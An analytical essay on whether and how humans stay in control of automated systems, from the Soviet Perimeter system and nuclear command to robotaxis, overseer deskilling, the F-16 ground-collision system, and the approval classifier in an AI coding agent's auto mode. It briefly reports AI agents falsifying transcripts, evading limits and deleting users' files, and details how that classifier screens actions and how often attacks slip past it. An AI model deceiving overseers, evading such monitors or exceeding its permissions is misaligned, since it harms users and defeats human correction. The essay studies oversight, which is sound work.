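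2. Electronic devices at the station would watch for two things, a break in communications with the general staff and nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If both occurred, the station would transmit a launch order to communications rockets based up to 600 miles away.
4. The rockets would launch themselves and fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order to fire.
5. The missiles would fire without any action by local crews.

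The Soviets tested the chain on 13 November 1984 by launching a communications rocket that sent a second missile its launch order. American intelligence saw two missiles launched 40 minutes apart, which looked like an ordinary test.

When nobody answers, Perimeter does nearly the opposite of what a coded lock does, and Blair calls the activating message "fail deadly". But silence alone would not have fired anything, because someone first had to activate the station and the sensors had to register explosions. These conditions reduce the chance of an accident less than they would if they were independent. Leaders would activate the system when they expected an attack, and a single nuclear explosion near Moscow, even an accidental one, could both trip the sensors and cut the lines. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know, but he was sure that it rose in a crisis.

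Accounts differ on whether a person would have made the last decision. Blair describes a small team that carried out mechanical procedures while everything else ran automatically. West Hawaii Today's 2012 portrait of Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, describes a handful of duty officers in buried concrete bunkers who might have had to decide whether to retaliate. Both accounts can be partly right. If the launch needed the team's action, the team counted as required humans under the removal test, whatever their orders said. It is unclear whether they would have felt free to refuse, with explosions overhead and no superior to ask.

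WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a *Wired* article in which two of Perimeter's builders, Yarynich and a colleague, said that the system was meant to restrain their own side. A leader who gets a doubtful warning of attack may feel forced to launch before the missiles land. If retaliation was certain even after the leaders' deaths, they might have found it easier to wait and check whether the alarm was false, as Petrov's was.

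This argument makes sense, but it comes from people who built the system and had reason to present it favorably. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which Yarynich later called utter stupidity because a threat deters only an enemy who knows about it. But secrecy would not have weakened the calming effect on Soviet leaders, who knew about the system.

Blair saw the delegation of authority to American commanders as the counterpart of Perimeter because similar signs would trigger both, namely lost contact with national leaders and nuclear explosions at home. In the American version, a general interpreted the signs. He might notice something a sensor would miss, but he might also act before the conditions were met, as LeMay had threatened to do.

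### Promises of human control

In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the researchers Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, calls this a valuable first step that followed an earlier American commitment. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials similarly describe the agreement as only a starting point.

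The promise doesn't specify what should happen by default when nobody answers. A government could keep it with coded locks, sealed letters or a general who has authority to launch, and perhaps even with a version of Perimeter in which duty officers made the last decision. A more useful commitment would also specify who decides and what happens if nobody can reach them.

Fakti.bg's *Армагедон на автопилот*, a Bulgarian news site's summary of an article by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, notes that the strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for an American Dead Hand to deter an attack on Washington. The former officials on ChinaTalk thought that Russia needed an automated chain of command and the United States did not. One likely reason is that a country confident in its hidden submarines can wait a long time for someone to give an order, because some of its weapons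 will survive.

Removing the human can also make a threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz asked more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. In one version people controlled the strike, and in the other an automated system would launch it. Fakti.bg's *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни* reports that in the automated version, the public were over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and the members of parliament were about 9% more likely to support backing down.

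Many participants did not change their minds, and answers to an imaginary crisis may not predict behaviour in a real one. But the result suggests a weakness in promises of human control, because a government that wants to frighten its opponents gains something by giving up the ability to change its mind, or pretending it has.

### When stopping is the right default

Stopping when nobody answers preserves human control with few drawbacks only if stopping is safe and someone will eventually answer. Holding a bank payment usually meets both conditions. Stopping is unsafe for a robotaxi in a junction, and it was impossible for the Helios flight. Missiles can wait safely, but if their commanders are dead, no order will ever come.

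It is hard to know in advance whether a silence will end, but its length is a clue. Suppose a robotaxi has stopped in a traffic lane and asked for help. In 99% of cases the answer takes half a minute on average. In the other 1% there is an outage, and the answer takes an hour on average. Suppose also that each minute in the lane carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a crash, while moving to the kerb without approval carries a single risk of 1 in 2,000. (All these numbers are invented, and the waiting times follow an exponential curve.)

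Moving is as risky as waiting five minutes, so waiting another minute is worthwhile only if the chance of an answer in that minute is above about 20%. At the start that chance is 86%, so the car should wait. After three minutes without an answer, the probability of an outage has risen from 1% to about 79% and the chance of an answer in the next minute has fallen to 19%, so the car should move to the kerb.

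The loss L from an unanswered request is a fixed number in the value formula, but here it grows every minute that nobody answers. An approval request should therefore have a time limit whenever waiting increases the loss. When the limit expires, the system should take a limited safe action rather than the action it asked about. For example, the robotaxi can pull over after three minutes and still leave the decision to cross the junction to a person.

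## Whether a required human stays in control

The remote assistant in Austin had the final say on whether a Waymo car could pass a stopped school bus, and the car passed it illegally, acting on the assistant's answer. Requiring a person to approve an action determines who decides, but it doesn't guarantee that the person can improve the outcome, or that they will still be able to after a year in the job.

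### What an approver needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions.

Suppose a benefits office uses software to look for fraud, and the rules say that no payment may stop until an official approves. The office can obey this rule and still fail any of the four conditions:

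- Causal power. The official can refuse, but the software then sends the case to one colleague after another until somebody approves. Sterz and colleagues call a choice that makes no difference a "pseudo-option".
- Epistemic access. The screen shows a fraud score of 87 out of 100, but not that the score comes from the earnings of another person with the same name.
- Self-control. The official has the whole file but has reviewed 200 cases since the morning and can no longer concentrate. Self-control here means being able to choose an action and carry it out, so a dull or exhausting job can take it away from a conscientious person.
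- Fitting intentions. The official sees the mistake but approves anyway, because every refusal requires a written report and an approval doesn't.

In all four cases the log shows that an official approved, and an innocent person loses their income.

The Germanwings co-pilot had the power, knowledge and self-control to fly safely, but he intended to crash the plane. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that employers can improve overseers' intentions by making the work more satisfying, though this may not stop someone who means harm.

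Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are also what makes a person morally responsible for an outcome. If so, an official who lacked the power or knowledge to prevent a mistake is not to blame for it. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree but don't say how much a particular job needs. This is a large gap, because an employer can always claim that its approvers know enough. Measuring how many bad decisions the approvers catch would test that claim.

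### Skills that fade

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that industrial plant operators' physical skills deteriorate when they stop controlling a process by hand and start monitoring a machine that does it. An experienced operator moves the process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, making the process swing back and forth around the target. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner when the machine hands over control. Handovers also tend to happen when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so the operator needs more skill than before automation but has had less practice.

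Air France flight 447 is the best-known example of a handover that failed. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice blocked the probes that measured its speed. Without reliable speed readings, the autopilot switched off. The aircraft was flying level and would probably have been safe if the pilots had left its pitch and power roughly where they were. Instead, one co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and slowed until its wings could no longer hold it up. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

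The flight computers normally prevent a pilot from stalling an Airbus in this way, but they had dropped that protection when they lost the speed readings. The stall warning was also misleading, because it went silent when the measured speed fell too low for the computers to accept and came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. French investigators found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The accident is therefore weaker evidence that skills fade than people often assume, since these pilots may never have had the skill they needed. Automation contributed either way, because it had given them almost no chance to learn.

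*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites more direct evidence from pilots and doctors. One of the studies it lists, *Flying the needles*, concluded that flight-deck automation erodes airline pilots' fine motor skills. But in a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand flying had held up fairly well. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks the computers usually handled, such as keeping track of their position and recognising a failed instrument. Losing these mental skills is the greater worry for someone who approves a machine's proposals.

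*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after several centres introduced it to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors detected adenomas less often after the AI was introduced. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop. Patients were not necessarily worse off overall, because the AI may have found more adenomas than the doctors' lost skill would have. The loss of skill matters most when the AI is unavailable or misses something.

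Requiring a human operator can become useless when the operator's skill fades and the machine improves, even if neither change would be enough alone. Suppose the cooling plant's proposals improve until 97% are good, while consulting the engineer still costs 0.5 and leads to 5% wrong refusals. Consulting the engineer is then worthwhile only if they catch more than about 66% of the bad proposals. An engineer who catches 80% is above that threshold, but losing a quarter of that ability would bring them down to 60%, which is below it.

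### Does overseeing harm the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who supervises an agent does less of the underlying work and so loses the knowledge needed to judge that work. Some people may never acquire the knowledge, for instance programmers who use an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language.

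They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approvals. If tired reviewers accept short, confident summaries more readily than long ones that mention doubts, a system trained on those approvals will produce more short, confident summaries, which give the next reviewers fewer reasons to refuse. This can happen without anyone intending it if the developer treats an approval as proof that the action was right.

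Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk and don't demonstrate it in a working product. Much of their other evidence comes from programmers' accounts of their own work and from studies of people using AI for tasks such as writing essays, which differs from supervising an agent. They respond to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often over many steps. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

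Fatigue is also different from lost skill. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but a night's sleep might have fully restored their performance. A break would not be enough for a programmer who has forgotten how a database works. Either decline can go unnoticed because approvals continue at the usual rate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that scrutiny can weaken in this way long before a serious mistake gets through.

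### Users who switch approvals off

Many users of AI agents can turn off the approval step themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises Anthropic's data on how people use its agents. The data suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users do, but also interrupt the agent more often. The *Consensus* takes this to mean that oversight changes form with experience instead of disappearing.

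By the removal test, these users have changed from required humans into people with an override. Their extra interruptions don't show that they have kept the same degree of control. Someone who approves each step can stop a mistake by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. An interruption can also come too late, since an agent can delete a folder in less time than it takes to read the command. But an experienced user who watches for the few moments that matter may do better than a new user who approves everything without reading it. To compare the two groups, we would need to know how many harmful actions each one stops, which a count of interruptions doesn't measure.

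In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of 290 reports of trouble with files. Users had accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Other users gave up different protections. One turned off a setting that blocked deletions so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks with known outcomes, 40% involved a loss that nobody could fully reverse.

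The 80 reports make up 28% of the total, but this isn't a measure of how dangerous automatic approval is, because nobody reports the sessions in which nothing went wrong. If users had approvals switched off in a tenth of all sessions, the figure would make those sessions look more than three times as risky as the rest. If they had them off in half of all sessions, it would make them look about 60% *less* risky. (Both calculations assume that all users are equally likely to report a problem.)

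Developers also remove approval steps. Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, so users who want to approve each action now have to turn that on. Given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers caught, the change may well have made most users safer. It also means fewer people will keep the habit of reading what the agent proposes.

### Competitors who don't wait

A company that keeps requiring human approval may lose business to one that doesn't. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues against trying to make AI safe by limiting it to advice and leaving all the actions to people. He calls a system that only gives advice a tool AI and one that acts on its own an agent AI.

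His economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that speeding up one step of a process can't save more time than that step took. As a machine gets faster, the person's step therefore takes up more and more of the total. Suppose that each task needs a minute of someone's time for approval:

| Machine's time per task | Total with approval | Share spent on approval | Speed-up from removing approval |
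|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 9% | 1.1 times |
| 1 minute | 2 minutes | 50% | 2 times |
| 6 seconds | 1.1 minutes | 91% | 11 times |

The owner of the slowest machine has little to gain by removing the approver, but the owner of the fastest could do eleven times as much work without one, and might remove the approver even if the machine made more mistakes alone. Branwen adds that people who only approve a machine's choices lose the skill to check them, so they eventually introduce more errors than they correct. In chess tournaments that let players use computers, the human at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, he writes, many losses came from the human's own errors, including clicks on the wrong square.

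He also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to study and how long to think learns better than one that can't. Even if this is true, it is a weaker argument against approval gates, because a machine can choose which examples to learn from without having permission to trade shares or delete files.

The strongest objection to the economic argument is that a rule binding every competitor removes the advantage of dropping the human operator. Airlines would save money by flying with one pilot, but none can undercut the others that way while regulators require two. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the spread of agents, but he expects the pressure to persist. The recent history of single-pilot flying is consistent with both views, since manufacturers pushed for it and the European regulator paused. The objection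 is much weaker in war, because no regulator has authority over both sides.

A company can also suffer in the market for having too little control. Branwen mentions Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 because of faulty software. He finds this unsurprising, since no high-speed trader could stay profitable if its software had to wait for many people. But the loss nearly destroyed the firm, and a rival soon took it over. Such losses discipline a company only after the disaster, and only if the company itself bears them.

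The pressure also depends on how many actions need approval. If the fastest machine in the table needed approval for only one task in 100, the average task would take 6.6 seconds instead of 6. A company could tolerate that increase far more easily than an elevenfold one.

### Blame that stays behind

The person at the controls often still takes the blame after the power to change an outcome has moved to the machine or its designers. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator's blame protects the technology and the people behind it.

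Newspapers blamed the Three Mile Island accident on human error, and the presidential commission wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept it minor "except for human failures". The operators made the accident worse by misreading the water level, but the control room had no direct indicator of that level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Elish also points out that the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and chose not to shut down the reactor.

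The same thing happened in part after Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking and decided that one person should watch the road alone for hours.

Misplaced blame also weakens control. If a company expects its operator to take the blame for an accident, it has less reason to pay for better displays, shorter shifts or a working stop button. Operators may respond by caring less. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than people who had a meaningful choice. It is uncertain whether such feelings make people less careful, but the possibility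 should concern employers who want vigilant operators.

### Oversight as reassurance

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm even before anything goes wrong. He examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

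Green's first criticism is that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges instead often overruled software that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. A judge who overrules the software may be weighing something it leaves out, so a disagreement isn't always a mistake, but the racial difference is harder to excuse in that way.

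His second criticism is that the promise of a human check lets governments adopt software they should have rejected. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, provided that its score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence because it found that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use the scores if they can't change a sentence. If they can, their value depends on how well judges use them, and the evidence suggests that judges use them poorly.

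The human check can then shield the people who chose the software from blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies bore more of the responsibility because they had put such a system into use.

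Green wants agencies to publish evidence that the software suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval before they use the software. He does not want governments to remove the human check and let the software decide alone. He also calls it an open empirical question how good human oversight could become with better design.

### The case for keeping a weak gate

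Someone who accepts most of these criticisms can still defend requiring human approval, partly because a low catch rate can add up over many steps. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten recognisably dangerous steps, and an approver catches each with the 13.6% probability that Anthropic measured. If the catches are independent, the chance of stopping the plan at some step is about 77%. At the 5% rate of testers late in a session, it is still 40%. These figures are optimistic, since an approver who misses one step is more likely to miss the next, and a capable agent's steps may all look harmless.

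A gate also creates a pause, which can help even if the approver never refuses anything, and it leaves a record of the system's question and the person's answer. Investigators could trace the Austin incident to a wrong answer because they knew both. A record helps less if it contains only the word "approved", and it can mislead if the system is able to falsify it, as some of OpenAI's agents did with their transcripts.

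The best argument for requiring a human is that the power to refuse is easier to keep than to restore. An official who has been approving everything can start refusing the day a newspaper exposes a fault, without any new law or software. If the office has abolished the post, it must first find staff, train them and rebuild the software around them, and its customers will have grown used to instant decisions. Similarly, airlines that needed fewer pilots would train fewer, and reversing that would take years.

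But regulators sometimes restore requirements quickly. Within days of the Germanwings crash, European regulators recommended that two crew members always be in the cockpit, though they relaxed the recommendation the following year. Airlines complied by having a flight attendant step in when a pilot left, which they could do because the attendants were already on board. The power to refuse is therefore hardest to restore when the people who held it have left or lost their skills.

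Green's second criticism is the most serious challenge to this defence, because it concerns what would have happened without the gate. A weak gate prevents some harm if the agency would have used the software anyway, but it may cause more harm than it prevents if it leads the agency to use the software more widely. A gate that stops 13.6% of harmful decisions reduces their total number only if it increases use of the software by less than about 16%.

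### What evidence could settle

Much of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could establish. To find out whether overseers lose skill, they could test the same people without AI every few months and compare them with similar people who don't use it. A software company could randomly assign willing users to manual or automatic approval and count the harmful actions in each group, a comparison the 290 reports lack. It is harder to learn whether oversight rules lead governments to adopt worse software, but researchers could compare what agencies bought before and after such a rule, or what agencies with and without one bought.

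Perfect data would not settle every part of the dispute. People who agree on what share of errors an approver catches can still disagree about how much delay that justifies, or about how much a right to refuse is worth if nobody has used it for years. Someone who loses their benefits may also think they were owed a decision by a person, even if the software makes fewer mistakes.

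## Ways to keep control with less dependence

Designers can often keep a person in control while needing that person less frequently. We can compare these designs by what the person still controls, how much time each one saves and what new failure it introduces.

| Design | What the person still controls | Time saved | New failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of high-stakes actions only | The actions on the list | Most requests disappear | The list omits a dangerous action |
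| Approval of a plan | The goal and the method | One review replaces many | The machine departs from the plan, or the plan leaves out a dangerous detail |
| Limits set in advance | The most the machine can do | No waiting within the limits | Many permitted actions add up to harm |
| Veto period | Whatever the person notices in time | Nobody has to answer | Nobody is looking |
| Automatic reviewer | The rules, and any cases the reviewer passes on | Few requests reach a person | The reviewer misjudges a case and nobody hears of it |
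| Takeover at the last moment | Everything until that moment | No request at all | The machine takes over when it shouldn't |

A system can use several of these at once. Claude Code, for example, combines plan approval, preset limits and an automatic reviewer.

### Asking only about high-stakes actions

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an approval gate that sorts actions before anyone sees them, based on how easily someone could undo each action and how much damage it could do. The gate blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. An action that nobody thought of therefore goes to the person instead of going ahead.

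*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), offers a more detailed scale for AI agents in banking. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that regulates national banks. The scale ranks 12 classes of action, roughly by how hard they are to reverse. Reading records and drafting text are near the bottom. Sending a message to a customer is hard to reverse, and moving money is irreversible. Changing access rights and creating other agents, which increase what the agent can do next, are at the top. On this scale, an agent that reads records unsupervised is less risky than one that prepares a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click.

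A system that asks for approval less often loses much less when the person is absent. In the cooling plant example, an engineer missed 5% of requests, and the plant lost an average of 5 per proposal as a result. If only one proposal in 20 needed approval, that average would fall to 0.25. The other 19 would go ahead unchecked, so the change helps only if most of the possible harm comes from the one that needs approval.

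The list is hard to draw up because, as Hsu and colleagues point out, several agents can together do something that none of them could do alone. For instance, one might retrieve account data, another build a transaction and a third submit it. Hsu and colleagues therefore want banks to test such agents as a group. The steps OpenAI's agents took to build their message board would also have looked harmless to anyone drawing up such a list.

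Designers can reduce the number of actions that need human approval by making more actions reversible. If a storage system keeps deleted files for 30 days, an agent can delete files without asking, and only emptying the archive needs approval. The operator can then catch a mistaken deletion at any time in the next month, rather than in the few seconds before approving it.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

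Claude Code can show users a plan before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. This gap doesn't show that users are more vigilant about plans. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and changing course is easy before work has started. Most single actions are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would refuse very few. To compare vigilance, researchers would have to put the same dangers into plans and single requests and count how many dangers users caught in each.

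The figures suggest that users read plans and have opinions about them. A plan also shows how the steps fit together, which a request to run one command usually doesn't. Approving a plan can save time too, even if people read it slowly. Approving 60 steps at 15 seconds each takes 15 minutes, so a user who spends five minutes on the plan instead saves ten.

But a plan can be too vague for its approval to control what the agent does. In an incident that Anthropic adapted from its internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a software project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Someone reviewing a plan that included the step "clean up old branches" would probably have approved it.

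A plan needs to list everything the system will change, and the system has to get approval again before changing anything else. The second condition is harder to meet because each action must be checked against the plan. If a person does the checking, most of the time saved is lost.

### Limits and veto periods

People can set limits in advance and let the machine act alone within them. Hsu and colleagues give the example of software that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds. No person could keep up with it, but people write the rules it follows. Similarly, an agent that pays invoices might handle small ones alone and stop for approval above a set amount.

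A cap on total spending per hour limits losses more reliably than a cap on each action, because an agent that can pay up to $500 at a time can still lose $500,000 in 1,000 payments. If the agent can spend at most $10,000 an hour and someone checks the accounts every eight hours, a fault costs at most $80,000 before a person sees it. People then have hours to respond instead of seconds. Knight Capital had no effective limit of this kind, and the US securities regulator later fined it for inadequate controls.

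Huang and Zhou recommend nesting several limits, so that an agent runs in a sandbox with restricted file and network access, a cap on how often it can use outside services, and a budget. If one limit fails, another may hold. They note that tighter limits also make the agent less useful, and that the hard part is finding the tightest set that still lets it do the job. The limits also have to work against an agent that is looking for ways around them, as OpenAI learned in July 2026.

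With a veto period, the machine announces its next action and carries it out unless someone objects in time. People can override the machine, but it doesn't need their approval to proceed. For example, a banking app might send a payment after ten seconds unless the user cancels it.

The protection a veto period gives depends mostly on its length. Suppose a manager checks their messages at random times, once every two hours on average. They would see about 8% of announcements within ten minutes and about 98% within eight hours. They would still have to recognise the bad ones, and if an agent sent 200 announcements a day, they would soon stop reading them. A long veto period therefore suits rare actions that can wait, such as closing an account. Even a long period is less safe when a hostile person can choose the timing, because that person can act on the first day of the manager's holiday.

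### How automatic review works in Claude Code

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier takes over most of the approver's work. According to Anthropic, an action passes through the following steps:

1. Before the agent reads a web page, a file or the result of a command, a separate program scans it for hidden instructions. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning for the agent.
2. When the agent proposes an action, fixed rules allow those that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. Users can add their own rules, but auto mode suspends very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program.
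3. The agent can edit files inside the user's project without a check.
4. Everything else goes to the classifier, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking.
5. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step, and either confirms the block or lifts it.
6. If the block stands, the agent learns the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task.

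In Anthropic's tests, adding the second look after the quick decision cut the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of real overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, because the classifier sometimes reversed a correct block.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic withholds the explanations because an agent might argue that an action is safe when it isn't. It withholds the results because they could contain instructions planted by an attacker. Without those results, the classifier couldn't check whose jobs the agent was cancelling in Ji and colleagues' test.

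Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts from sources the agent doesn't control. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives information about which files have unsaved changes. Before the agent uploads code, the classifier checks whether the destination is public or private. This seems promising because it gives the classifier missing information without letting the agent argue for its own actions.

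These changes followed tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% rate makes the classifier look slightly better than it is, because Anthropic had used some of the attacks to improve it.

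Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it stops instead. Mistaken blocks alone would rarely trigger either response, since at a rate of 0.4%, 20 of them would take about 5,000 ordinary actions.

The rule brings in a person when the agent is stuck, not when the classifier is uncertain. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier's usual mistake was to treat the user as having consented when they had not. Those cases never reach the user, who could have settled the question at once. A reviewer that checked with the user whenever consent was doubtful would catch more of these mistakes but interrupt the user more often.

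How much control users give up with auto mode depends on what they would do without it. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely, and that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the program to stop asking about commands. For these users, auto mode's classifier adds a safeguard. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

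### The F-16's ground-collision system

Fighter pilots sometimes fly mechanically sound aircraft into the ground because they pass out in a hard turn, become disoriented or focus too long on a target. Such crashes account for a minority of F-16 losses but most F-16 pilot deaths. For years the only protection was a warning, which an unconscious pilot can't respond to.

In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. Its computer continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot, who can override the system at any point.

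The developers gave the collision-avoidance system three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. They put avoiding collisions last because pilots had resisted the idea of such a system, with good reason. Pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and a system that took over the controls during an attack or a low pass could get them killed. They would also have switched off a system that kept interfering, which would have left them without its protection.

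The system waits until a pilot who intended to pull up would already have done so, which leaves no time to ask the pilot first. An F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second loses roughly 177 metres of height every second. It needs about 470 metres to pull out, plus another 177 if it takes a second to roll level, so the system must act at about 650 metres, less than four seconds from the ground. If it allowed the pilot three seconds to answer a request, it would have to ask at nearly 1,200 metres, where a pilot attacking a target might still be diving deliberately, so most of the requests would be false alarms.

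In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his aircraft went into a steep dive. His instructor, flying nearby, shouted over the radio for him to recover and got no response. The system pulled the aircraft up, and the student regained consciousness and flew home.

By the early 2020s the Air Force and Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credited the system with saving more than ten pilots and about as many aircraft. These counts depend on judging whether the pilot would have recovered without the system, though there is little doubt in cases like the student's.

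The pilot loses almost no control under this design, because the machine acts only when the pilot has run out of time. Uber's test car in Tempe did the reverse and left the last-moment action to the person. But the F-16's designers had an unusually well-defined problem, because the ground is fixed, the aircraft's motion is predictable, and no pilot wants to crash. People can seldom calculate the last safe moment to stop an AI agent's mistake, and the agent may be unable to identify which outcomes its user would want to avoid.

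### When the ride-along person can leave

Aurora began running heavy trucks in Texas in May 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat. ABC15's *Aurora ready to roll out driverless trucks in Phoenix* (2026) reports that an observer sat in the back at first. Weeks later PACCAR, which makes the trucks, pushed for the observer to sit behind the wheel while the trucks still had prototype parts.

Putting an observer in the trucks changed very little about how they drove, though it looked like a retreat. Aurora said that it had no safety or technical problem and that the observer could have sat in any seat, since they did not interact with the truck when it was driving itself (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). By the removal test, the truck could drive without the observer, but it couldn't leave the depot without one because its manufacturer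 wanted one on board. More safe miles might reassure such a manufacturer, but its decision also depends on its own parts, reputation and legal exposure.

In July 2026 Aurora introduced trucks made by another company, International, with nobody behind the wheel. An employee may still ride in the back on some trips to give feedback and help with breakdowns. FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* cites Morgan Stanley as saying that PACCAR and Volvo had not fully approved running their trucks without an observer. The bank's analyst called the empty cab one of the last milestones that investors and customers were waiting for, so for them, too, the observer mattered mainly as a sign of confidence.

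Tesla's robotaxi service started in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat of every car. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* reports that a handful of cars began running without an employee in January 2026, and that about 25 were doing so by April. In August, Bonk (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be driving without human monitors. Tesla began offering public rides in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin in September and in Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

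*Understanding Robots* found that every Tesla robotaxi in California still had a safety driver because state regulators required one. Tesla's technology is equally capable in other states, so the requirement differs because each state wants a different amount of evidence before the driver can be removed.

The two companies also differ in how easily they could bring back a human driver. Aurora was able to put an observer behind the wheel within weeks because its trucks still had a driver's seat. If Tesla found a serious fault in the Cybercab, it could add a monitor in the passenger seat but not a driver who could steer. A company that removes the controls as well as the driver needs stronger evidence of safety, because it gives up the easiest remedy for a fault, which is to put a driver back in the vehicle.

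### How many miles are enough

If a fleet has serious failures at random, at a rate of λ per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is e<sup>−λn</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so a company needs about 3/λ miles without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below λ. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven. A company would therefore need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its driverless fleet's death rate is no higher.

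Aurora's trucks had driven nearly 440,000 miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. Even if they had no fatal crashes over that distance, we could conclude only that their fatal crash rate was below about one in 147,000 miles. Aurora designed its new equipment to last a million miles, so driving 300 million miles would take the full design life of 300 trucks.

The test is also hard to pass. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering 300 million miles without a death, and a fleet ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. After a single death, the distance needed rises to about 474 million miles.

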